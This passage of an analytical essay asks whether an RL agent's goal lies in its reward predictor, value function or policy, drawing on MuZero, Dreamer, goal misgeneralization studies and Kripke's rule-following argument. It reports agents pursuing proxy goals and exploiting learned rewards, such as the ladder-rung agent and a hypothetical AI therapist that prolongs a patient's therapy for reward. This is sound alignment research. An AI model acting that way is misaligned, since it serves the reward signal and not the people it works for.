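The second factor in each product is the value function's estimate after two steps, when the wall is 3 or 7 steps away. The agent goes right. If it looks 3 steps ahead with the same three learned parts, the simulated path to the left reaches the coin and earns $0.9^3\approx0.73$, which is more than 0.59. The agent then goes left, provided its policy prior lets the search try that path.

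Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, found a mismatch of this sort inside MuZero. They replaced its usual search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action whatever the policy's probabilities. Performance collapsed, even when they also replaced the learned model with the real game, leaving the value function as the only learned part of the search. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, trying each of the five actions once and picking the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy alone. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function makes its largest errors on actions the policy rarely takes. They didn't test whether those errors point toward some other goal or are just noise.

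### Replacing the reward predictor

One way to find out which part of an agent holds its end is to change one part and see whether the agent behaves differently. Reversing the sign of every predicted reward could change MuZero's next move, but not the next action Dreamer 4's policy takes. The table applies the same test to the other parts and to further training, assuming that Dreamer 4's rule for moving between prompts doesn't use the reward head.

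| Part replaced | Dreamer 4's next action | MuZero's next action | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward predictor | Stays the same | May change | Dreamer 4's other heads adjust to the new predictor. MuZero's new predictor adjusts back to the game's rewards. |
| Value function | Stays the same | May change | Dreamer 4's adjusts to predicted rewards, and MuZero's mainly to received ones. |
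| Policy | Changes | May change | Dreamer 4's adjusts to its reward and value heads, and MuZero's to the results of its search. |

The last column shows an odd difference between the two agents. Dreamer 4 uses its reward head to train the policy but not to choose actions, so replacing the head would eventually change the policy, within the limits set by the penalty for departing from human-like play. MuZero uses its reward predictor when choosing actions, but training on the game's actual rewards would soon correct a replacement.

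If MuZero's reward predictor were replaced, its immediate response would also depend on its value function and policy. In a game where rewards are rare, most searches may not reach any reward, and the value function would still reflect the old rewards. The policy would still direct the search toward actions that used to be rewarded. Hamrick and colleagues compared versions of MuZero on eight tasks, with a random policy scoring 0 and full MuZero 100. A version that searched during training but used only the policy at test time had a median score of 90.3. Search at test time was crucial in only a couple of tasks, such as Go on a small board. But this doesn't show that MuZero would mostly ignore a new reward predictor, because the policy they tested had learned from searches that used the existing one, so the two were unlikely to conflict.

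*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar experiment, in which the rewards change and the agent has to relearn them. Each environment has two targets. Target 1 initially gives a reward of 4 and target 2 a reward of 2, so the agent learns to head for target 1 from almost everywhere. Then the reward at target 1 drops to 1. From then on, every training episode starts in a small zone around target 1 that the agent can't leave, so it learns about the new reward without any new experience elsewhere. The researchers then test the agent from starting points all over the environment. An agent that plans with up-to-date rewards should head for target 2.

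They tried this on DreamerV2, an ancestor of Dreamer 4, and PlaNet, an earlier relative that plans with predicted rewards at every step and has no learned policy. The task was to steer a simulated two-jointed arm. Neither agent switched to target 2, partly because the reward predictor was wrong. When the agent kept its old recordings, the predicted reward at target 1 stayed too high. Clearing them corrected that prediction, but the network lost what it had learned about rewards everywhere else. So we can't tell from this experiment what the agents would have done with a correct new reward predictor.

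*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) comes closer to showing it. In that study, DreamerV2 adapted after discarding only the outdated recordings from the area where the reward had changed. This fits the last column of the table, since DreamerV2 trained its policy in imagination throughout.

MuZero adapted less well than one might expect of an agent that searches. *The LoCA Regret* (2020), which introduced an earlier form of the two-target test, found that MuZero adapted much better than a simple agent without a model but still far from ideally, even on the easy task of driving a car up a hill. Wan and colleagues believe the value function is partly responsible, because MuZero updates it only with values computed for states it has visited. In other states, the old estimates remain and keep drawing the search toward target 1.

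### Goals and habits in animals

Psychologists use a similar test, called outcome devaluation, on animals. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. They then return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so the rat can't learn anything new about what pressing brings. If it presses less than before, its behavior must depend on the food it expects and how much it now wants that food, and psychologists call the pressing goal-directed. If it presses as much as before, they call the pressing a habit.

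Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* why the test is informative. They suggest that the hallmark of goal-directed behavior may be that a goal combines flexibly with new knowledge. Someone who wants to run a marathon without injury will start stretching after learning that it helps. Their example of devaluation is a rat that, after minimal training, stops going to the place in a maze where water used to be. But moving the water changes a fact about the maze, not the value of water, and an agent may respond to one kind of change and not the other. For example, Dreamer 4's policy can walk to a tree in a new place because it sees the tree on the screen, but it can't respond to a new reward head without retraining.

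By the standard of devaluation, Dreamer 4's policy is a habit, and MuZero is goal-directed to the extent that its search can override its old values and probabilities. But "habit" suggests something more rigid than these policies are. Brown and Young's maze agents acted without any search, but a single ranking of objects predicted most of their choices. An agent that favored a red cross over a blue ring, and the ring over a black diamond, usually also favored the cross over the diamond. Unrelated habits wouldn't have to fit a single ranking.

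Dreamer 4 also takes a task prompt as input. If an engineer changes the prompt from mining a log to crafting planks, the policy switches tasks immediately. So this agent would pass a devaluation test in which the experimenter changed the prompt, but fail one in which the experimenter replaced the reward head. Making a rat ill doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of change, because the illness might alter what the rat's brain predicts about the food or act more like a new prompt.

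### The case for each part

The best reason to locate the agent's end in the reward predictor is that the other parts are trained on its output. Dreamer 4's value head estimates how much predicted reward will follow, and its policy learns to obtain that reward. If engineers lost both heads, they could train new ones from the reward head, but they couldn't easily recover the reward head from the policy, because many reward functions fit the same behavior. The reward predictor also resembles an end more than the value function does, because it rates a state for its own sake rather than for the reward expected to follow.

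This argument is weaker for MuZero, whose value function learns mainly from the game's actual rewards. It also has a problem with Dreamer 4. De Font Reaulx's 2026 philosophy slides define basic value as a quantity that causally regulates motivation in proportion to its size. Dreamer 4's reward head doesn't meet that definition once the agent is acting, because it has no influence on the finished policy.

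A reward predictor's numbers are not an end on their own. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language, and the preferences they stand for to its meaning. A reward of 7 has no meaning until something adds up rewards over time and compares the totals. If the predictor gives high rewards for coins, a search that maximizes the total will seek coins, while one that minimizes it will avoid them.

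The case that the value function holds the agent's end is stronger in agents that search, because their searches are short. If every step brings the same reward and the discount is 0.997, a search 10 steps deep gets about 3% of its total from predicted rewards and 97% from the value function. Experiments with MuZero also suggest that the value function matters a lot. In the three games He and colleagues tested, MuZero played substantially better throughout training when it planned with its value network than when it used its policy alone. When random imagined play replaced the value network, planning added little or nothing.

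*Human preferences as RL critic values*, an essay on how to align brain-like AI, argues that a critic may primarily govern human behavior too. It adds that engineers might find a system's values much easier to read and edit in its critic than in its action habits. But a value function rates means highly as well as ends, and a Dreamer agent no longer uses its value head or its reward head once training is finished.

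The case for the policy is that it controls what the deployed agent does. In CoinRun, it took the agent through the wall while the critic's estimate was falling. A commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* makes a similar argument about people. The commenter has never tried heroin and doesn't want to, although their reward circuitry would probably rate it very highly. Someone who examined only that circuitry would get the commenter's values wrong, because the aversion, which came from the commenter's history, is stored in the actor. If the commenter became addicted, the new desire would be in the actor too.

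But the policy may be the least durable of the three. Further training in imagination could change it while the reward head stayed the same. In MuZero, the policy's probabilities only guide the search, which can select a different action if it finds a better one.

### Does reward only shape the agent?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against the assumption that a trained agent will seek reward. His test for a "reward optimizer" is whether the agent reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task, rather than complete the task without getting the reward.

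Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Later the robot learns that it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason it would want to. The reward strengthened whatever computations had led the robot to put trash away, and those were probably about trash. Pressing the button would also train the robot to press it again instead of cleaning up, so a robot that wanted the trash put away would have a reason not to press it.

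Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If the robot's goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects as much as it favors getting reward. He thinks the proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward don't show that a real agent will seek reward, because they assume far more exploration than a real agent would do. A person, for example, doesn't become addicted to a drug they have never tried, however rewarding it would be.

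The argument fits the CoinRun actor well. Rewards for reaching the coin produced a policy that moves right, even through a wall. In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, in which rewards adjust the policy directly and the agent has no world model. CoinRun used this kind of method. Dreamer 4 has a world model, but its policy also learns from scored sequences and then acts without a search, so much of the argument seems to apply to it too. The reward head shaped the policy, but the policy doesn't have to contain a copy of the reward head.

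The argument is harder to apply to an agent that searches. Turner grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible plan, would maximize reward, but he doesn't consider it a realistic model of trained systems. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the essay, the writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. MuZero gives some support to both views. Its search picks actions partly because they lead to predicted reward, but it also depends on a value function and a policy shaped by past training.

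Such a search maximizes predicted reward, though, which may differ from the signal the button sends. A plan to press the button would score well only if the reward predictor rated button-pressing highly. If the predictor had been trained only on examples of trash going into cans, its rating would depend on how it happened to generalize.

A footnote complicates Turner's comparison with people. In it, he guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He concludes that reward is unlikely to be an agent's main motive, but allows that it may be a weaker one. He also says he hadn't analyzed agents built from language models, which can have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

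### When there is no single answer

If all three parts favor the same outcome in the situations that matter, it makes no practical difference which of them holds the end. If they disagree, the answer may depend on what one wants to predict. A deployed Dreamer 4 might have a reward head that favors the coin and a policy that runs to the wall. The policy shows what the agent will do without further training, while the reward head is a better guide to what it would do after enough further training in imagination. An engineer deciding whether to retrain the agent would need both predictions.

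For an agent that searches, the answer may depend on how far ahead it looks, even if we only ask about its behavior tomorrow. The agent in the earlier example goes to the wall if it looks 2 steps ahead and to the coin if it looks 3 steps ahead. If a faster computer gave it time for the third step, it would go to the coin instead of the wall, although it had learned nothing new. Saying that it really wants the coin and that a short search is a handicap assumes that the reward predictor is a better guide to what the agent wants than the value function is.

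Sometimes the conflict produces behavior that serves none of the parts. Wan and colleagues also ran their two-target test on simple agents in a small grid. Two of the agents learned that target 1 had lost most of its reward, but their planning didn't properly spread this change to the rest of the grid. They mostly moved back and forth without going to either target, and earned nothing. An agent without a model did better because it kept going to target 1 out of habit.

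## Can a means be learned as an end?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that learned to collect keys and kept collecting them when they were no longer useful. The agent moved through a maze containing keys and chests. It picked up keys by touching them, and touching a chest while holding a key opened the chest and used up the key. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost any key the agent could reach was useful.

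The test had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still routinely collected every key before opening the last chest. The detours for extra keys brought no reward and delayed the remaining ones. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in the top right corner. An agent whose goal was to own many keys would have had no reason to do this, because it already owned those. It may have learned to move toward anything that looked like a key.

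Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to seek keys because it found keys more often than it opened chests, and the two were correlated. Chests were so common in training that an agent looking for keys would soon run into one, so its score depended mostly on finding keys.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* rebuilt the game on a small grid, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. Ordinary training kept producing agents that collected too many keys until about 10% of the levels had surplus keys. In another maze, where a mouse had to learn to seek cheese and not the dish it usually lay on, it was enough to separate the two in about 1% of levels. Collecting a surplus key only delays the agent, which gives training little to correct. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because correcting a mouse that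 had learned to run to a corner also took about 10%, and that mouse often missed its cheese altogether.

### What a reward predictor would learn about keys

These agents had a policy and a value function but no reward predictor. A reward predictor trained on the same levels would probably not have rated keys highly, because picking up a key always earned zero reward, as did most steps to the right in CoinRun.

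The value function should rate keys highly, since they lead to chests. But suppose it has learned that each key in the inventory leads to about one more opened chest. With four keys and two chests left, it may predict four rewards when only two are available. An agent that plans with this value function could collect useless keys even if its reward predictor rated every key at 0.

The reward predictor itself usually treats a means as an end only if the rewards it learns from include some credit for the means. Designers sometimes add this credit on purpose, as with the bicycle agent that rode in circles, but it can also get in by accident. In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) found that Dreamer 3's reward head often predicted no reward at all for rare events, because predicting a reward one step too early or too late produces a larger error than always predicting 0. They therefore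 spread each recorded reward over the neighboring steps before training the head. This considerably improved the agent's performance on three simulated tasks: working at a desk, turning a block in a robot hand and loading rocks into a truck.

In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, most versions of this method made the agent worse. Of the three ways Lee and colleagues compared, spreading the reward only over later steps worked best, spreading it in both directions came second, and spreading it only over earlier steps worked worst. Heads trained to predict rewards early also predicted more rewards that never came, which Lee and colleagues suspect made it harder to learn a good policy.

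When a reward is spread backward in time, standing next to a diamond earns part of the reward for mining it. This is harmless in the recordings, because a player gets this early reward only if they mine the diamond a moment later. But the reward head has to predict the early reward from the situation so far, without information about what the agent will do next. An agent training in imagination could therefore collect the early reward and never mine the diamond.

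### A small error with the worst possible result

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward function gives a state credit for what it leads to. They start from the relative value of a state,

$$V_*(s)=\lim_{\gamma\to1}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(r(s_t)-r_*)\right]$$

where the agent starts in $s$ and follows the best policy, and $r_*$ is that policy's average reward per step. Relative value measures how much of a head start a state gives the agent. A learned reward function $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, for some positive $c$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1,

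$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

The numbers $c$ and $k$ only allow for a change of unit and a constant bonus. The degree of conflation is $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the learned function is nine parts reward and one part value.

Their example has three states, which we can call the common state, the means and the end. In the common state the agent can stay or try to leave, and each attempt has a small chance of taking it to the means. From the means it can go straight to the end or stay. The end always leads back to the common state. The common state has a reward of 0, the means minus 1, and the end a large positive reward.

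Suppose the end's reward is 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 50 per step. A full cycle then takes 52 steps on average: 50 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. The agent can earn at most $(20-1)/52$, or about 0.37, per step. It does worst if it stays at the means forever, earning $-1$ per step.

Now suppose the reward predictor predicts the correct rewards for the common state and the end, but a reward of 1 for the means. The predicted reward is then $21/52$, or about 0.40, per step for the full cycle and 1 per step for staying at the means. An agent that maximizes predicted reward goes to the means and stays there, which is the worst possible policy, even though the predicted reward for the end is 20 times that for the means. Any predicted reward for the means above $20/51$, or about 0.39, would have the same effect.

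This takes little conflation. If we set the relative value of the common state to 0, the means has a value of about 18.3 and the end about 19.6. The means has a reward of minus 1, but it is almost as valuable as the end because it is one step from a reward of 20. Conflation of about 7% is therefore enough to make staying at the means the best policy, and about 10% raises the predicted reward of the means from minus 1 to 1. When the end's reward $M$ is large and the chance $\epsilon$ of leaving the common state is small, the threshold for staying is roughly $1/M+\epsilon$. With a reward of 1,000 and a chance of 1 in 1,000, it is only about 0.2%.

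Marklund and colleagues prove the general result for this three-state environment. However small the minimum degree of conflation, every policy that is best according to the learned reward earns a true average of minus 1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. Slight conflation isn't disastrous in every environment, though. In the example with a reward of 20, conflation of 5% would do no harm.

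### When is conflation dangerous?

It is so sensitive because the agent can't return often to the high-reward state and can stay indefinitely in a state that is valuable but unrewarding. If the agent could always leave the common state in one step, a cycle would take only three steps, and the predictor would have to rate the means above 10 before staying there became the better plan. The keys in the maze were also safer, because the agent could pick up each key only once and would eventually run out.

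Whether the agent stays at the means also depends on how heavily it discounts later reward. Marklund and colleagues measure average reward over unlimited time, which ignores delay. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a predicted reward of 1 at the means, staying there forever is worth 10, but going on to the end is worth about 21.7, so the agent goes on. Staying becomes better at discount factors above about 0.97. Dreamer 4 uses 0.997, so an agent with that discount factor would stay.

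Marklund and colleagues cite a real case in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where other researchers had trained agents on learned reward functions. The agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned function rewarded reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. It could earn that reward repeatedly, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A patient might first resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. If the learned reward is high for each short success in itself, the therapist may keep the patient on one-minute exercises, since curing the patient would end the therapy and the rewards that come with it.

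Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers only the three-state environment and that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real environments. The ladder and the therapist fit the general idea, but neither shows how little conflation would be enough outside the three-state environment.

### Why human choices carry anticipated value

When people compare two clips of behavior, they usually care about what each is likely to lead to. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, with a small penalty for every step. One clip shows a single step away from the treasure, and another shows two steps toward it. The second clip has a larger total penalty so far, but most people would prefer it. Similarly, someone who cares only about winning at chess will usually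 prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen.

Marklund and Van Roy model such choices by adding the value that the person expects from the clip's last state to the rewards in the clip. The probability of choosing clip $h$ over clip $h'$ is

$$P(h\text{ over }h')=\sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s_t)+V(s_T)-\sum_t r(s'_t)-V(s'_{T'})\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference in score into a probability, $s_T$ and $s'_{T'}$ are the last states, and each sum covers the states before the last. The usual method of learning rewards from comparisons assumes that people judge only the rewards inside the clips. If they also judge the future, the method has to explain that part of their choices as reward.

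In the simplest case, each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state. The starting state's reward is the same in both clips and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states reached. But the learner models the choice as depending on those states' rewards, so it learns a reward function that equals the value function plus a constant.

This is the second theorem of Marklund and colleagues. It assumes that people's choices follow the formula exactly, and that the learner sees an unlimited number of these choices and can give each state any reward. The comparisons must also connect all the states, directly or through other states, or the learner couldn't place them on one scale.

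In the example with a reward of 20, this learner rates the means about 18.3 above the common state. By its predictions, staying there earns 18.3 per step, while the full cycle earns only about 0.73. A third theorem shows that this learner produces the worst policy whenever the end's reward is above a fairly low threshold, about 1.02 in this example. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the learned function would be a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment there too, but their theorems cover only single steps.

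The outcome can be much better if the learned function rates actions instead of states. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume that people judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best ones. The usual method then learns each action's advantage under the best policy. Knox and colleagues show that this advantage is the true reward after potential shaping, with each state's value under the best policy as its potential. Using it as a reward therefore keeps the same policies optimal and does not reward lingering. In the three-state example, the agent would lose about 1.37 for every step it stayed at the means.

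This result requires an exact advantage function, but a learned one has errors. If the errors give some loop of actions a slightly positive total reward, an agent can repeat that loop forever.

Marklund and Van Roy's solution is to learn two functions from the same choices, one for reward and one for anticipated value. They tested it on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach one corner of a grid. One wrongly believed the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so put a high value on all the corners. The method recovered the same reward function from both people's choices. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both clips in a comparison ended in the same state, because the anticipated value then cancels out.

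Dreamer 4's reward head learns from logged game events, not from human comparisons, so it wouldn't absorb value in this way.

### How to tell a means from an end

A commuter who takes the train only to get to work has no reason to take it after her office closes. If she stops, that is good evidence that she wanted the ride as a means. If she keeps riding, she may like trains, but she may also be riding out of habit or not know that the office has closed. Continuing is therefore weaker evidence than stopping, and the test works best when we know she has heard about the closure.

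The agent in the maze kept collecting keys after they had stopped being useful. The screen showed how many chests were left, but training had never required the agent to compare that number with the number of keys it had. It may have sought keys for their own sake, or it may have acted as if each key would still open a chest. Even an agent that cares only about chests should pick up an extra key nearby if there is a chest for it, so collecting several keys at once isn't evidence for either explanation.

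Further training with surplus keys would probably stop the behavior, but it would change the whole network, so we couldn't tell whether the agent had lost a desire for keys or learned when keys are useful. An agent like Dreamer 4 allows a cleaner test. Engineers could freeze its reward head, make sure its world model correctly predicts what keys do, and retrain its value and policy heads in imagined mazes with too many keys. If the reward head gives keys no reward, the new policy should learn to leave useless ones alone. If the reward head rewards keys in themselves, the new policy should keep collecting them whenever the reward is worth the detour. This would show whether the reward head rewards keys as an end, although the old policy might have collected them for another reason.

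The original training levels can't provide this evidence, because keys were scarce and almost every one could open a chest. An agent that wanted keys only to open chests would have behaved almost the same as one that wanted keys for their own sake. The same difficulty arises with a system that seeks its grader's approval, if the grader has always approved good work and only good work.

In the three-state example, an agent with the true reward function and an agent that gives the means a reward of 1 both keep trying to leave the common state, and both go to the means as soon as they can. They behave differently only after they arrive, when the first agent moves on after one step and the second stays. If the means stopped leading to the end, the first agent would no longer go there, because it would incur a penalty of 1 and gain nothing.

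## Do the finished weights settle what the agent wants?

Once training is over, engineers have the agent's weights, so they can give its reward head any input and read off the predicted reward without waiting for the agent to reach a revealing situation. How much this shows about what the agent wants depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the training data determine the weights, whether the weights determine the outputs, and whether the outputs determine the agent's end.

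The training data do not determine the weights. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents differed only in their random seed and still ended up with different preferences.

The weights settle the reward head's outputs, because a finished head is a fixed function from latent states to numbers. Some world models choose the latent state partly at random, so the same image may get slightly different ratings on different runs, but the weights also fix the probability of each state. They already determine how the head would rate a coin stuck to a ceiling, even if nobody has ever checked.

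It is an open question whether the reward predictor's outputs determine what the agent wants. Suppose the predictor rates a yellow gem as highly as a coin. The agent may want gems as well as coins, or it may want only coins and mistake the gem for one. An engineer who knew the predictor's output for every possible input would still have to choose between these descriptions, or explain why they don't really differ.

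### The dispositional answer

Assume for now that the reward predictor holds the agent's end. On the simplest view, the agent then wants whatever its predictor would rate highly in any situation, including situations it will never meet. This view treats wanting as a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. A thing can have a disposition without ever showing it, as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it.

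On this view, an agent whose predictor rates the wall above the coin wanted the wall all along, even in levels where the two were in the same place. Its behavior in those levels didn't show which one it wanted, but an engineer could have found out by running the predictor on a picture of each object alone. The view also allows for degrees of wanting, since the ratings are numbers.

### Plus and quus

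Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known objection to answers of this kind. Kripke discusses what people mean by their words, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), his challenge also applies to the contents of thoughts.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives his main example. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. We ask her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because what she has always meant by "plus" is a different function, quus:

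$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. The skeptic accepts her arithmetic and her memory, but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. That fact would also have to show why she ought to answer 125, not just why she does. If there is no such fact, what she meant is indeterminate, even if she remembers her past perfectly.

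The rewards in an agent's training can fit more than one goal. If every training level had fewer than 57 obstacles, the rewards would fit "reach the coin", but also "reach the coin in levels with fewer than 57 obstacles, and avoid it in all others".

The woman's dispositions seem to solve this. She was already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked, so she didn't mean quus. Similarly, an engineer can run the reward head on a level with 60 obstacles and see whether its rating of the coin drops. Kripke's skeptic replies that dispositions are finite too. The woman would die before she finished adding some very long numbers, so her dispositions also fit a function that equals the sum for all the numbers she could manage and 5 for the rest. But if she means plus, as Boghossian (1989) points out in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, there are infinitely many truths about how she ought to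 use the word.

The philosopher Jared Warren has a reply to this that Guardo (*Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, 2021) finds promising. The woman could never finish a very long sum, but she is disposed to carry out each step correctly, and the steps together determine the answer.

A reward head has an output for every possible input. The number of possible inputs is finite, because the head reads a fixed number of numbers and the computer stores each with limited precision. A head that reads 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each has $2^{16{,}000}$ possible inputs, which is far too many to list.

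This only shows that the head's dispositions cover all latent states, but an end is usually about the world. If a closed chest produces the same latent state whether or not it holds a coin, the head has to rate both cases equally. Its outputs therefore can't show whether the agent would rather have the coin in the chest.

Another of Kripke's objections doesn't apply well to these agents. Guardo, in *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, argues that people know what they mean without inferring it, but have to infer how they would answer an addition problem with enormous numbers, so meaning can't consist in dispositions to give such answers. Dreamer 4 has no comparable knowledge of its own ends for a theory to explain.

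### The problem of error

A more serious difficulty is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose someone reliably answers 10 for 6 + 5, 11 for 6 + 6 and 12 for 6 + 7. We would normally say that she means plus and gets these sums wrong. But if she means whatever function her answers follow, we have to say that she means some function other than plus and computes it perfectly.

The same issue comes up with trained networks. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) report that language models trained on addition were nearly perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, but none removed the collapse. We would naturally say that these models fail at adding long numbers, but we could also say that each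 succeeds at computing a function that matches addition only for short numbers. Barman and colleagues conclude that the models never learned the rule for addition, because a system that had learned it should get worse gradually as it ran into limits such as memory.

Suppose a reward head outputs 0.9 for a coin and 0.95 for a pattern of yellow static. The 0.95 is an error relative to the true reward. But if the agent's end is whatever the head rates highly, its outputs can't be wrong about that end, and the agent wants the static slightly more than the coin. This would erase the distinction between goal misgeneralization and reward-model exploitation, because the agent would want every state that the predictor overrates.

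Some inputs don't correspond to any possible picture. In the coin game, the coin feature is always 0 or 1, but an engineer could set it to 50, and a predictor with a weight of 0.2 on that feature would output 10. The agent would count as wanting this impossible input far more than any real coin. Limiting the output to between 0 and 1 would prevent such a large rating, but a meaningless latent state might still get 0.999 when a diamond gets 0.97.

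If an argument of Kripke's is right, the weights alone may not show which outputs are errors. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes a 1984 lecture in which Kripke argued that malfunctioning is not a physical property of a machine, because a machine malfunctions only relative to a program it is supposed to be running. We know what our calculators are supposed to do because people designed them, but if a device "just fell from the sky", we couldn't tell from its physical makeup which of its outputs were malfunctions.

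Suppose two teams end up with reward heads that have exactly the same weights, but one team wanted an agent that reaches coins and the other wanted one that reaches walls. A high rating for the wall is an error in the first team's agent and correct in the second team's.

*Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the standard account of physical computation can avoid Kripke's criticisms without circularity. If so, we could say that a computer with a memory fault is still running a certain program, but badly. That would not make the rating of 0.95 for static an error, because a computer with no faults outputs it too.

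We also can't determine the agent's end from what its designers intended. If an agent's end were by definition what its designers intended, no agent could learn the wrong goal.

*Answering Kripke's Skeptic* argues that dispositions to make mistakes are not a serious problem for many dispositional answers. Defenders could adapt these answers to a reward head in three main ways: count only its outputs in normal conditions, discount outputs that more training or reflection would correct, or accept that the agent wants some very strange things.

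### Counting only normal conditions

Warren gives the most developed version of the appeal to normal conditions. Berg (2025) explains in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* that, on Warren's view, someone means plus by "+" if her disposition to answer with the sum is general and stable in normal situations. A disposition is general if she shows it in the overwhelming majority of such situations. It is stable if the share of other answers approaches zero as she keeps trying. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with how her mind works.

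A frozen reward head will rate the static at 0.95 every time, so requiring generality and stability doesn't exclude that rating or any other. What the agent wants therefore depends entirely on which conditions are normal.

Warren bases normality partly on history. Oxygen affects how people think, but it doesn't count as interference, because human minds evolved and developed with oxygen around them. For a reward head, the corresponding normal conditions would be those in its training data. This excludes the static, but also every level in which the coin is away from the wall. All the candidate rewards give the same outputs under the remaining conditions, so those outputs can't make it a fact that the agent wants the coin rather than the wall.

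Training history can also make poor viewing conditions normal for an agent. Berg describes someone who sees cows on a dark, foggy night and calls them horses. It seems reasonable to discount this and ask what she would say in good light. We might similarly discount a maze agent's choice of a yellow gem if the gem was only a few pixels wide. But the original yellow-line agent saw objects at that size throughout its training, so blurred images were normal for it.

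A wider definition would count every situation that the real environment can produce. This includes the moved coin and excludes latent states that no image could cause, so it is the best of these options for a simple game. But it assumes that one particular environment is the relevant one. In Minecraft, where players can build almost anything, someone might arrange blocks into the pattern that the head overrates. That pattern would then be a normal situation, and the agent would count as wanting it.

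When an agent searches, we also have a reason not to ignore impossible states, because their predicted rewards can affect which plan it chooses. The malformed explosions in Talvitie's Shooter game had this effect. If ends are supposed to explain behavior, it would be odd to leave out ratings that help produce it.

Even under good conditions, an agent's behavior may not show whether it wants something or mistakes it for something else. Berg gives the example of a person who can't tell elms from beeches and calls both "elms" in full daylight, although she knows they are different trees and that the word refers to only one. We would say that she is misapplying the word, even though her dispositions suggest that she means "elm or beech" by it. Similarly, if a reward head rates coins and gems equally at high resolution, considering only good conditions doesn't show whether the agent wants both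 or confuses them.

Guardo raises a more general difficulty, which he calls the privilege argument. A person may have two dispositions at once, to answer 125 when sober and 5 when drunk, and a dispositional theory must explain why the sober one fixes what she means. Saying that it gives the right answers would be circular, because which answers are right depends on what she means. Guardo compares this with memory research, where scientists who locate general knowledge in the neocortex can support the claim with evidence from brain injuries and scans. He thinks dispositional theories have no comparable explanation of why certain dispositions matter.

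Reward predictors may offer more evidence about what the agent wants. Engineers can find out which outputs influence the agent's behavior by changing some of them and watching what it does, and we could give those outputs more weight. But this doesn't show which ratings are mistakes, since a patch of static that the predictor overrates can influence the agent's search as much as a coin can.

### Discounting what would be corrected

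Another approach is to discount any output that would change if the agent learned more. Berg mentions a theory on which a speaker means red by "red" if she would apply the word to red things once she had all the relevant information. For a reward head, we could continue training and keep only the ratings that don't change.

The result of further training depends on the new data. If engineers add levels with the coin away from the wall and reward only the coin, the head will learn to rate the coin highly and the wall at zero. If they reward only the wall, it will learn the reverse. Either course of training would "correct" the original head, so we can't use this test until we have decided which rewards are right. If we choose the designers' rewards, every agent that can still learn will count as having wanted what its designers wanted, and goal misgeneralization will count as a temporary mistake.

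Berg makes a related objection about language. If a speaker's dispositions already make "cow" mean "cow or horse", then she was right to call a horse a cow, and she would be irrational to take it back after learning what cows look like. Taking it back makes sense only if she meant only cows all along. Similarly, more training may correct an agent's mistake about its end or give it a new end, and the change in the weights doesn't show which happened.

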